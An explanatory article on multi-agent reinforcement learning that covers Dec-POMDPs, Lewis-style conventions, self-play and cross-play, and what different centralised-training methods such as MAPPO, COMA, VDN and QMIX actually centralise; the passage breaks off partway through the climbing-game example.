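# Centralised training and self-organised conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

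## Cooperative learning tasks and conventions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn from rewards by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, simulated cars or players of a card game, and they often have to cooperate. A designer can train the whole group with one optimiser and shared information, or leave each agent to learn alone from its own experience. Agents that learn alone often still develop a common practice that nobody chose for them, such as keeping to one side of a corridor. Such a practice is a convention in the sense that the philosopher David Lewis worked out in 1969.

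Ordinary reinforcement learning has one agent, which at each step observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves the estimate partway towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For example, if the estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next action has a value of 3 and the discount is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.17. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly to raise expected reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement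 Learning* (Amato, 2024) extends these two families of methods to multiple agents.

### Two robots in a corridor

The standard formal model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In it each agent sees only part of the state, and all agents share one reward. Take two delivery robots in a corridor two lanes wide and ten cells long. They start at opposite ends and each has to reach the other end. A Dec-POMDP of this task has the following parts:

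- A set of agents: the two robots.
- A set of states, with a probability for each starting state. A state here gives the positions of both robots, and each robot starts in a random lane at its own end.
- A set of actions for each agent. Each robot can go forward, change lanes or wait. The joint action is the combination of what both do at one step, so there are nine.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action. A robot that tries to go forward might succeed 95% of the time and slip otherwise.
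- One reward function for the team, say −1 per step, −50 for a collision and +20 once both robots have arrived.
- A set of observations for each agent: its own lane, and whether its sensor detects anything in the two cells ahead.
- An observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations. The sensor might miss the other robot one time in twenty.
- A horizon (the number of steps, say 30) or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses only one of the two.

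A solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy for each robot. A local policy maps the robot's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The history matters because a robot whose sensor misses an obstacle now may have detected it a step ago; Amato warns that policies which react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. The value of a joint policy is the total reward it earns on average:

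$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s_t$ the state and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the joint action at step $t$.

Finding the best joint policy is very hard, even for small problems. If each of two robots has only two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps a robot can meet 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the pair has 16,384. Over five steps the pair has 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion. Cleverer search helps in practice, but not in the worst case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which rules out any algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time.

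If both robots could see the full state, the problem would reduce to an ordinary single-agent one over joint actions. Even then, they could fail to coordinate if each planned alone. Suppose both robots start in the same lane, facing each other. One of them has to change lanes, and the team does equally well whichever it is. Each robot may work out a perfect plan for the team, but if they choose different plans, either both change lanes and face each other again, or neither does.

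### Training, execution and whose reward counts

The Dec-POMDP requires each robot to act on its own history during execution, when the robots are at work, but it does not specify how to find the policies. During training, a designer can use everything a simulator has access to, which may include both robots' positions, observations and policies. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), which Amato calls the most common approach, uses this information. Without a simulator or some other separate training phase, the robots have to learn while they work, each from what it can observe.

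A shared reward is also a special case. If each robot has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. If two firms own the robots and each cares only about its own delays, both still lose from a collision, but each gains when the other's robot changes lanes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes identical, overlapping and completely opposed objectives, and notes that symmetric objectives need not be identical. For example, two agents that each want the same prize for themselves have symmetric objectives but are in conflict. Even teammates with identical objectives, who win or lose the prize together, can fail because good strategies for the same goal may be incompatible.

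### Lewis's definition and the driving game

Lewis was interested in regularities that a group maintains even though others would also have worked. In the smallest example, two drivers approach each other on a road. Each chooses their own left or right, and both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | Other driver: left | Other driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

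A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Both-left and both-right are the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. In either one, a driver who switches sides reduces their reward from 1 to 0.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver goes left with probability $p$, going left earns $p$ on average and going right earns $1-p$. These are equal only at $p = 1/2$, so if both drivers toss a fair coin, neither can do better by changing, and each earns 1/2 on average. But this equilibrium is unstable. If the other driver goes left slightly more often, say with $p = 0.51$, going left becomes the better choice. A driver who responds by going left more often gives the other a stronger reason to do the same, and the pair moves away from the coin toss towards both going left.

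Two strangers can't do better than a coin toss by reasoning alone, because the payoffs favour neither side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) makes this point against the most ambitious theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, which prescribes randomising in games like this one. Something outside the payoffs, such as precedent or chance events early in learning, has to break the tie.

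Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that meets five conditions. Everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Everyone also prefers that all conform, provided that nearly all the others do. The fifth condition is that there is an alternative regularity, which nobody could follow together with the first, that everyone would prefer all to follow if nearly all the others did. Lewis adds that these conditions must be common knowledge: everyone knows that they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

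The knowledge conditions fit learning agents poorly. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, showed that agents can form large-scale conventions through habit-like learning, in which they only update stored values from experience. Such agents need no theory of what the others know. Several philosophers have also criticised the common-knowledge condition for humans. According to *Convention for One* (2026), later work has kept the idea that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem. For learning agents, it is enough to define a convention as one of several workable equilibria, which persists because each agent does best by following it when the others do.

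### Norms, agreements and best solutions

Social norms look similar to conventions, but the incentives differ. A driver who expects others to keep right has good reason to do the same, whereas someone who expects others to share a common resource fairly may be tempted to take more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) bases the distinction on this difference, stating that following a social norm is almost never in one's immediate interest. Sanctions are one way to make following a norm worthwhile. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) even defines social norms as collective patterns of sanctioning. A rough way to tell a convention from a social norm is to ask whether people would still follow it without punishment. Drivers would still keep right without traffic police because they want to avoid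 a crash.

The distinction between conventions and norms is not entirely clear. Lewis expected conventions to become norms because people reproach those who break them. People also follow some norms even when they are completely anonymous and face no sanction.

An explicit agreement can start a convention, but many conventions begin without one. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. Prisoners of war have settled on cigarettes as money with no central guidance. Agreement can't fully explain the origin of language, since people would need a language in which to agree. Two robots that learn separately to keep right have organised themselves, whereas an engineer who programs them both to keep right has designed the rule, even though the equilibrium is the same.

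A solution that is best whatever the others do is also not a convention. People slice bread with a knife and not a fork because the knife works better, and a child copies the practice for that reason. *Convention for One* takes this example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. But a solution that is worse than its alternative can still be an equilibrium. If both-left earned each driver only 0.6, a driver who switched to the right alone would earn 0, so a group could get stuck on the left. Arbitrariness therefore seems better treated as a matter of degree, as some recent philosophers argue, and a convention can be worse than its alternatives.

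### Two hard cases

The first case is breathing, a habit that no alternative could replace. Everyone breathes and expects everyone else to, but breathing is not a convention under Lewis's definition or the thinner one, because nobody's reason to breathe depends on what others do.

*David Lewis On Convention* (2020) denies that a convention needs an alternative, and the philosopher Seumas Miller has raised the same objection using the stag hunt. In this game two hunters earn 2 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter earns 1 whatever the other does. A hare hunter doesn't care what the other hunts, so by Lewis's fourth clause hunting hare can't be a convention. Hunting stag then has no conventional alternative, so it isn't a convention either, although it looks like one. The equilibrium definition avoids this problem. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are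 equilibria, and each hunter's best choice depends on the other's, so both count as conventions.

Brushing one's teeth in the morning is harder to classify than breathing because a person could choose another time, but the habit doesn't depend on whether others do the same. *Convention for One* argues that some private habits are conventions between a person's past and future selves, such as always using the same door of a chicken coop in winter so that the snow there stays trampled. It concedes that some of its examples are borderline. With several agents, one can test whether a shared behaviour is a convention by changing what the others do, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent's best action changes. If it doesn't, the behaviour is not a convention among them.

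A rule that favours one party can pass that test. Suppose the two robots with different owners are in the same lane again. If one stays and the other changes, the one that stays earns 2 and the other earns 1, but both earn 0 if they make the same choice. "Robot A stays, robot B changes" is an equilibrium. B would earn more under the opposite rule, but given that A stays, B earns 1 by changing and 0 by staying. B also earns more than it would with no rule, since in the mixed equilibrium each robot stays with probability 2/3 and earns only 2/3 on average. A coin toss that both can see, with the winner staying, would be fairer and earn each robot 1.5 on average. Traffic lights work on a similar principle. Köster and colleagues built this kind of conflict into their game, where a berry of an agent's favourite colour gave a reward of 2 and any other berry gave 1.

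Lewis's own definition has more trouble with rules of property. Suppose two agents meet over an item and follow the rule that whoever holds it fights and the other backs off. The holder would rather the other side never fought at all, so the preference for general conformity fails. The economist Robert Sugden counts the rule as a convention anyway, and dropping Lewis's fourth clause is enough to admit it. This only works if a fight is worse than backing off. (The payoff table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each fighter 1/2 and the one who backs off 0, which would make fighting the best choice every time.)

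### Self-play and cross-play

Because either side of the road works, two training runs may end on different sides. Researchers detect this by comparing the self-play score, which is the reward agents earn with the partners they were trained with, to the cross-play score, which is the reward they earn with partners from a different training run. If two runs produce the joint policies $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$, the first run's self-play score is $J(\pi_1^{(1)},\pi_2^{(1)})$, while $J(\pi_1^{(1)},\pi_2^{(2)})$ is a cross-play score. "Self-play" also names a training method in which agents improve by playing with copies of themselves or with each other, and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses the term in this sense.

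Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time when paired. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, define this situation formally, calling two conventions incompatible if combining one agent's part of the first with the other agents' part of the second does not give an equilibrium.

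The gap between agents trained together and strangers widens with more options. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and get 1. Strangers who each pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11, but they would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever.

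*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports a similar failure with language models. One copy of GPT-3.5 was trained to yield to ambulances on the right, as in the United States, and another to yield on the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters chose the opposing rules, the result shows how much a mismatch can impair coordination but doesn't indicate how often mismatches arise.

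A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores doesn't rule out conventions that all the runs share. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents from five separate runs and found that cross-play closely matched self-play. This is good evidence against conventions peculiar to one run, but agents would score just as well if all five runs had settled on the same side of the road.

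Anyone who puts robots in a corridor has to decide whether to train them together, with shared information and a common optimiser, or have each robot learn alone. They also need to know whether the resulting coordination will still work when a robot is replaced or the corridor changes, and whether the people who walk there can understand it.

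## What can be centralised in training

Suppose an engineer claims to have trained the two corridor robots "centrally". That could mean at least six things:

- One controller picks the joint action and tells each robot its part.
- Each robot picks its own action, but training uses a critic (a learned estimate of future reward) that takes in what both robots observe and do.
- Each robot has its own value estimates, and training combines them into one value for the team.
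- Both robots receive the same reward.
- The robots use the same neural network, or learn from the same stored experience.
- The robots learn in the same run, and so adapt to each other.

An engineer can make most of these choices separately. For example, two robots can share a reward without sharing a network, or the reverse. Only the single controller has to stay in place once the robots start work. The engineer can delete a critic by then, because it only guides training.

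The usual label, CTDE, doesn't specify which of the six apply. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, knows of no formal definition and applies the term to any use, during learning, of information or coordination that the agents lack during execution. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, compared nine agent designs and explicitly listed value decomposition, shared weights and centralisation as separate features that a design could have or lack.

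### One controller or separate learners

Central Q-learning treats the whole group as one agent. It keeps an estimate for every joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in every state $s$, and after each step it applies the ordinary Q-learning update:

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a})\leftarrow Q(s,\mathbf{a})+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q(s',\mathbf{a}')-Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the team's reward and $s'$ the next state. If the controller can't observe the full state, it uses the combined histories of all the agents instead.

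Independent Q-learning, which Tan introduced in 1993, gives every agent its own estimates. Agent $i$ uses only its own history $h_i$, action $a_i$ and reward $r_i$:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i)+\alpha\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i(h_i',a_i')-Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big)$$

The two rules estimate different quantities, despite their similar form. Suppose the robots face each other in the same lane, and going forward is worth 10 to robot A if B changes lanes and −50 if B stays. A central learner stores both numbers. If robot A learns alone, it stores only one value for "forward", which moves towards the average over B's recent behaviour. That average is −20 if B changes lanes half the time and 4 if B does so nine times in ten. The correct value for A to store therefore changes as B learns, even though the corridor stays the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

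The central learner needs much more space to store the extra detail. Two agents with five actions each have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions, so a joint table needs 25 entries per state, while two separate learners need 5 each. Ten such agents have 5¹⁰ joint actions, or nearly ten million. The gap grows again if the table needs a row for every combination of observations. The lower half of this table assumes ten possible observations per agent:

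| | One joint table | Separate tables, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, entries per state | 25 | 10 |
| 10 agents, entries per state | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 2 agents, 10 observations each | 2,500 | 100 |
| 10 agents, 10 observations each | about 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 500 |

At four bytes per entry, the largest joint table would take up about 390,000 terabytes. A neural network can replace the table's rows because it generalises across observations. But a standard Q-network still has one output per joint action, so it would need nearly ten million outputs for ten agents.

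A controller can avoid listing every joint action by choosing each agent's action in turn, given those it has already chosen. For ten agents with five actions each, it then makes ten choices among five actions. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier controller for the strategy game StarCraft that worked this way. The value of a later choice still depends on the earlier ones, so the learner has to generalise across different combinations of earlier choices.

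Central control also requires every robot's observations at every step of execution. If all the robots can see the full state, the engineer can give each one its own part of the joint policy. Splitting the policy this way usually fails with partial observations. The best joint policy may have robot A change lanes because of something that only B's sensor detected, and A can't follow that rule using only its own observations. According to Amato, methods that learn a central policy first and split it up later are uncommon for this reason.

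### Critics with everyone's information

Actor-critic methods learn two things at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the reward to come. Training makes an action more likely when the critic's estimate for it is good. With a centralised critic, agent $i$ changes its policy parameters $\psi_i$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\big]$$

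The estimate $Q$ depends on the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all agents, while the policy $\pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history. Amato stresses that such a critic estimates how well the current set of separate policies performs, not what a central controller could achieve.

Two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) show what a centralised critic changes. PPO is a single-agent actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, applied it to each agent separately and called the result independent PPO, or IPPO. Each agent's critic $V_i$ takes in only local information. After a step, the agent computes an advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted:

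$$A_i=r+\gamma V_i(h_i')-V_i(h_i)$$

The original version combines such terms over several steps. The agent then adjusts its policy to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i\mid h_i)}$$

Take a robot that changed lanes with probability 0.5 before the update, and let $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in the original paper. However well the lane change went, raising its probability above 0.6 in one update does not improve this objective any further. If the lane change went badly, there is no further improvement from lowering the probability below 0.4.

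Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps PPO's clipping and gives the critic global information. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) distinguish MAPPO from independent PPO (IPPO) only by the critic's input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes the critic as $V(h_i,c)$, where the central information $c$ can include the joint action, the joint observation or both. In StarCraft, Yu and colleagues tried one global input tailored to each agent and another with the redundant features removed. In the football simulator they used, each player's own observation describes the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same method there.

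A centralised critic can also help to work out which agent deserves credit. When the team earns one reward, a robot that did nothing useful gets the same signal as the partner that solved the problem. COMA, the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, gives each agent its own advantage:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

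The sum is a counterfactual baseline, which averages the critic's estimates over the actions agent $i$ might have taken while holding the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed. Suppose robot B waits, and robot A's policy is to change lanes with probability 0.5, wait with probability 0.3 and go forward with probability 0.2. If the critic's estimates for these actions are 10, 4 and −40, the baseline is 5 + 1.2 − 8 = −1.8. Changing lanes then has an advantage of 11.8, waiting 5.8 and going forward −38.2. Weighted by A's probabilities, the advantages average to zero, and the baseline adds no bias to the gradient.

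COMA also avoids the ten million outputs. Its critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action the remaining agent can take, so it needs only five outputs. The number of inputs grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, developed MADDPG in the same year, for continuous actions such as a speed or a steering angle. Each agent has a policy $\mu_i$ that outputs one exact action, and a centralised critic of its own. The policy follows the gradient

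$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(\mathbf{x},a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\big]$$

where $o_i$ is the agent's observation, $\theta_i$ its policy parameters and $\mathbf{x}$ the observations of all agents, possibly with extra state information. If the critic predicts that robot A would do better by going slightly faster while B's action stays the same, A's parameters move in that direction. The critic itself learns by reducing its squared error against the target

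$$y=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(\mathbf{x}',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

where the next actions come from slowly updated copies of everyone's policies, and $Q_i'$ is a similar copy of the critic. Because each critic predicts its own agent's reward $r_i$, the method also works for agents with different or opposed rewards. Computing the target normally requires access to the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues also describe a version in which each agent learns approximations of those policies from the others' observations and actions.

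### Adding up and mixing individual values

Value decomposition keeps separate estimates for each agent but trains them as parts of one team value. In the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, the team value is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the target $r+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i(h_i',a_i')$. The error passes back through the sum into every agent's network, so no agent needs a reward of its own. Each $Q_i$ is only that agent's share of the total and does not predict any particular reward.

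The sum makes it easy to find the best joint action. If robot A's estimates are 3 for changing lanes and 1 for staying, and B's are 2 and 4, the best total is 3 + 4 = 7. Each robot finds its part by choosing the action with its own highest estimate. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 numbers in total instead of nearly ten million.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that this shortcut doesn't require a sum. It is enough that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's:

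$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX therefore feeds the individual estimates into a mixing network whose weights can't be negative. A second network generates those weights from the full state, so the same individual estimates can combine differently in different states. The robots need neither network after training. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later version of the QMIX paper, points out that the mixing network only has to receive action values from the agents and send gradients back. In principle, the agents could run their own networks on separate machines and exchange fairly little data.

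A small game from the original paper shows the benefit of mixing. The first agent picks one of two payoff tables, and then both agents choose A or B. In the first table the team earns 7 whatever it does. In the second it earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of per-agent values can reproduce the second table, because an agent's switch from A to B adds 1 if the other agent chooses A and 7 if the other chooses B. VDN's estimate for the best outcome in the second table was 6.51, below its estimate of roughly 7 for the first, so the first agent would pick the first table and the team would earn 7 instead of 8. A monotonic mix can represent the second table exactly.

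Neither VDN nor QMIX can exactly represent the robots' standoff. Suppose the team earns 1 if exactly one robot changes lanes and 0 otherwise. If A's estimate for changing is at least as high as its estimate for staying, the monotonic rule requires the team's estimate to be at least as high when A changes as when it stays, whatever B does. But if B changes too, A's changing lowers the team's reward from 1 to 0. If A's estimate for staying is higher, the same problem arises when B stays. Rashid and colleagues note that, in general, QMIX can't perfectly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same step. The same dependence makes conventions necessary. VDN and QMIX can still learn a convention, since the agents only need estimates that rank the right actions first. Once B nearly always stays, A's training data come almost entirely from cases in which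 changing lanes works.

### Shared rewards, networks and training runs

A shared reward involves some centralisation, though people rarely describe it that way, because something has to compute it. The corridor robots earn +20 once both have arrived, so a system that can observe both robots has to inform each of them. This takes no extra work in simulation. Yu and colleagues added up their football players' individual rewards to get the team reward, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave each IPPO agent the team reward instead of an individual one. For robots that learn in a real building, the shared reward could be the only thing that needs a central server.

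Parameter sharing means that all agents use one network and that everyone's experience updates it. The agents can still behave differently, because they have different observations, and designers often add an identifier to each agent's input. Sunehag and colleagues define a joint policy $\pi$ as agent invariant if, for every reordering $p$ of the agents,

$$\pi(p(\mathbf{h}))=p(\pi(\mathbf{h}))$$

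In words, if the agents swap histories, they also swap actions. Two robots that share a network without identifiers satisfy this condition. If the network is deterministic and the robots meet face to face with identical histories, both change lanes or both stay. With identifiers, the network can learn to make robot 1 stay and robot 2 change lanes.

Keeping right is different because all the robots can follow the same rule. If one network controls every robot and comes to favour the right, they all start keeping right at once, without having to reach agreement. The same pattern among robots with separate networks is much better evidence of self-organisation.

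Agents can also share experience without sharing a network. Many methods store past time steps in a replay buffer and draw random samples from it for training. MADDPG's buffer records the observations, actions and rewards of all agents together, while each agent keeps its own policy and critic. VDN and QMIX also need joint records, because they add or mix the agents' values for the same time step.

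Co-training is easy to overlook because nearly every method relies on it. Amato notes that even methods described as fully decentralised usually assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time. That would be a strong assumption for robots from two companies sharing a corridor, where one may get a software update every night and the other once a year. Agents can also learn in turns, as in HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO without parameter sharing, which updates one agent at a time while holding the others fixed. Amato counts this as CTDE because it requires coordination that is absent during execution. However, simultaneous updates with a common algorithm also require some coordination, so the boundary between CTDE and decentralised training is not sharp.

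Agents that train together can develop matching habits even if they share nothing else. Two robots with separate networks, rewards and memories can both learn to keep right because each learned while the other was there.

### Eight methods and what each one centralises

The table gives the standard form of each method in a cooperative task. "Optional" means that the update rule works either way.

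| Method | One controller | Centralised critic | Combined team value | Shared reward | Shared network or experience | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Q-learning | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only one learner | Only one learner |
| Independent Q-learning | No | No | No | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| IPPO | No | No | No | Yes | Network | Yes |
| MADDPG | No | One per agent | No | Optional | Experience | Yes |
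| COMA | No | One for all | No | Yes | Network | Yes |
| MAPPO | No | One for all | No | Yes | Network, if agents are alike | Yes |
| VDN | No | No | Sum | Yes | Experience; network optional | Yes |
| QMIX | No | No, but the mixing uses the state | Monotonic mix | Yes | Experience; network optional | Yes |

By the end of 2024, Amato judged that MADDPG and COMA were no longer widely used, although many other methods now used centralised critics. Researchers often used VDN as a baseline. QPLEX, which extends QMIX to every case where the agents' own best choices together form the best joint action, was among the strongest CTDE methods. MAPPO and IPPO also did very well on the standard benchmarks.

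*ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na et al., 2026) still treats MAPPO, MADDPG and HAPPO as the main earlier policy-gradient approaches. Its own method handles a simultaneous decision as if the agents committed to their actions one after another. Each agent's critic also takes in the action probabilities of the agents before it, and learns from the critic of the next agent in the chain. This is another form of centralised training, but it does not use a single critic for the whole team or assume that the team value splits into individual ones.

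### When "independent" and "centralised" describe the same setup

Two recent papers give opposite names to nearly the same training arrangement. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that move through a grid to a common goal as "fully independent" Q-learners. The agents share one Q-network and one replay buffer of 100,000 steps, and each agent's input includes an identifier. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also train one Q-network on every agent's experience, and each agent acts on its own observation. They call this "centralised" training and reserve "decentralised" for agents with separate networks.

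Learning with shared parameters has been called both independent and centralised, for different reasons. Foerster and colleagues called their baseline independent actor-critic, even though all agents share one actor and one critic, because the critic estimates only a local value, which depends on the agent's own action and not on the joint action. Whiteson says the same of independent Q-learning with shared parameters in the lecture slides *Centralised Training for MARL* (2021). Amato instead asks whether the agents could learn the same way during execution, with no central facility. They couldn't, because they have to share a network while they learn, so IPPO with shared parameters counts as CTDE. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe IPPO as independent learning but add that it uses centralised training "solely through sharing network parameters".

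Which usage is better depends on the question. IPPO is a sensible independent baseline for studying whether a critic should take the joint action as input, provided that the methods being compared share parameters to the same extent. But a shared network is a serious confounder in a study of how conventions form without a designer or central optimiser, because one optimiser sets every agent's behaviour. The separate Q-learners of Gross and colleagues are a cleaner case, although they still have a common reward and learn in the same run.

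The difference affects how to read Yamaguchi's results. Coordination among the grid agents was stable in small, sparse grids and broke down as the grids became larger or more crowded. When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, this pattern disappeared, and success no longer depended on how crowded the grid was. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the pattern and that it isn't an artefact of the algorithm. But in a shared network the identifier is the only built-in difference between agents, so the test can't separate the effect of independent learning from the effect of sharing, though a run with separate networks could.

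## The argument for centralised training, and the objections

The usual argument for centralised training has four premises and a conclusion:

- Each agent's partners are also learning, so its environment keeps changing.
- A shared reward doesn't reveal which agent earned it.
- Separate learners avoid joint actions that are good but risky while their partners are still exploring.
- A simulator provides everyone's observations and actions at no extra cost.
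- Training should therefore use this information.

The premises are all at least partly true, but they support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Information available in training doesn't automatically improve the policies, and some common ways of using it make learning worse.

### Partners that keep learning

The convergence proofs for ordinary Q-learning assume that an action in a given state always has the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails when a partner is also learning. For example, the corridor robot's value for going forward rose from −20 to 4 as its partner became more likely to change lanes. The distribution for a given joint action stays fixed, so a learner that records joint actions avoids this problem.

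Exploration adds more noise. If each of $n$ agents takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, warn of a vicious circle in which agents adapt too quickly to each other's exploration and create further instability.

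But non-stationarity doesn't have to prevent learning. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed that independent Q-learners in a repeated game with a shared reward almost surely end up playing an equilibrium if learning rates fall on the usual schedule, every agent keeps trying every action, and exploration gradually fades. The guarantee is fairly weak, because convergence can be very slow and the equilibrium can be poor.

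They also tested "joint-action learners", which store a value for every joint action and estimate a partner's behaviour from its past choices. In a game that gave a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, these learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent ones. To choose its own action, each learner averaged its joint values over its estimate of the partner's behaviour, which gives roughly the same value that an independent learner stores directly.

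A centralised critic has a similar limitation. It receives the partners' actions at the current step as input, but the later rewards it has to predict depend on all the agents' current policies. When any policy changes, the critic is partly out of date.

### One reward for the whole team

Suppose ten robots each deliver a parcel with probability 1/2, and the team's reward is the number of parcels delivered. One robot's delivery adds 1 to the reward, but the total from the other nine has a standard deviation of 1.5. With a hundred robots, it is about 5. A robot can still learn that delivering is worth 1 more than failing, but it needs a lot of experience. Matignon and colleagues discuss this in terms of "learnability", which is how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own actions compared with those of others. Learnability is often low in fully cooperative tasks.

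An alternative is to reward each robot only for its own deliveries. This works if the robots don't get in each other's way, but a robot that gets no reward for its partners' deliveries has no incentive to let them pass in the corridor. The reward has to be sensitive to the agent's own actions and aligned with the team's goal, and it can be hard to design one that is both.

Giving the critic more information through centralised training does not by itself solve credit assignment, which is why COMA needs its counterfactual baseline. A separate critic for each agent already solves part of the problem. It estimates the team's average reward given its own agent's action, so once it is accurate, variation in the other nine robots' results averages out and its estimates for delivering and failing differ by 1. Learning an accurate estimate is difficult, however.

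### The climbing game

The premise about risky actions has the clearest support. In the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier, one agent picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action pays 11. But suppose the column agent is still exploring and picks at random. The row agent's actions then earn, on average:

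- Row 1: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- Row 2: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- Row 3: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

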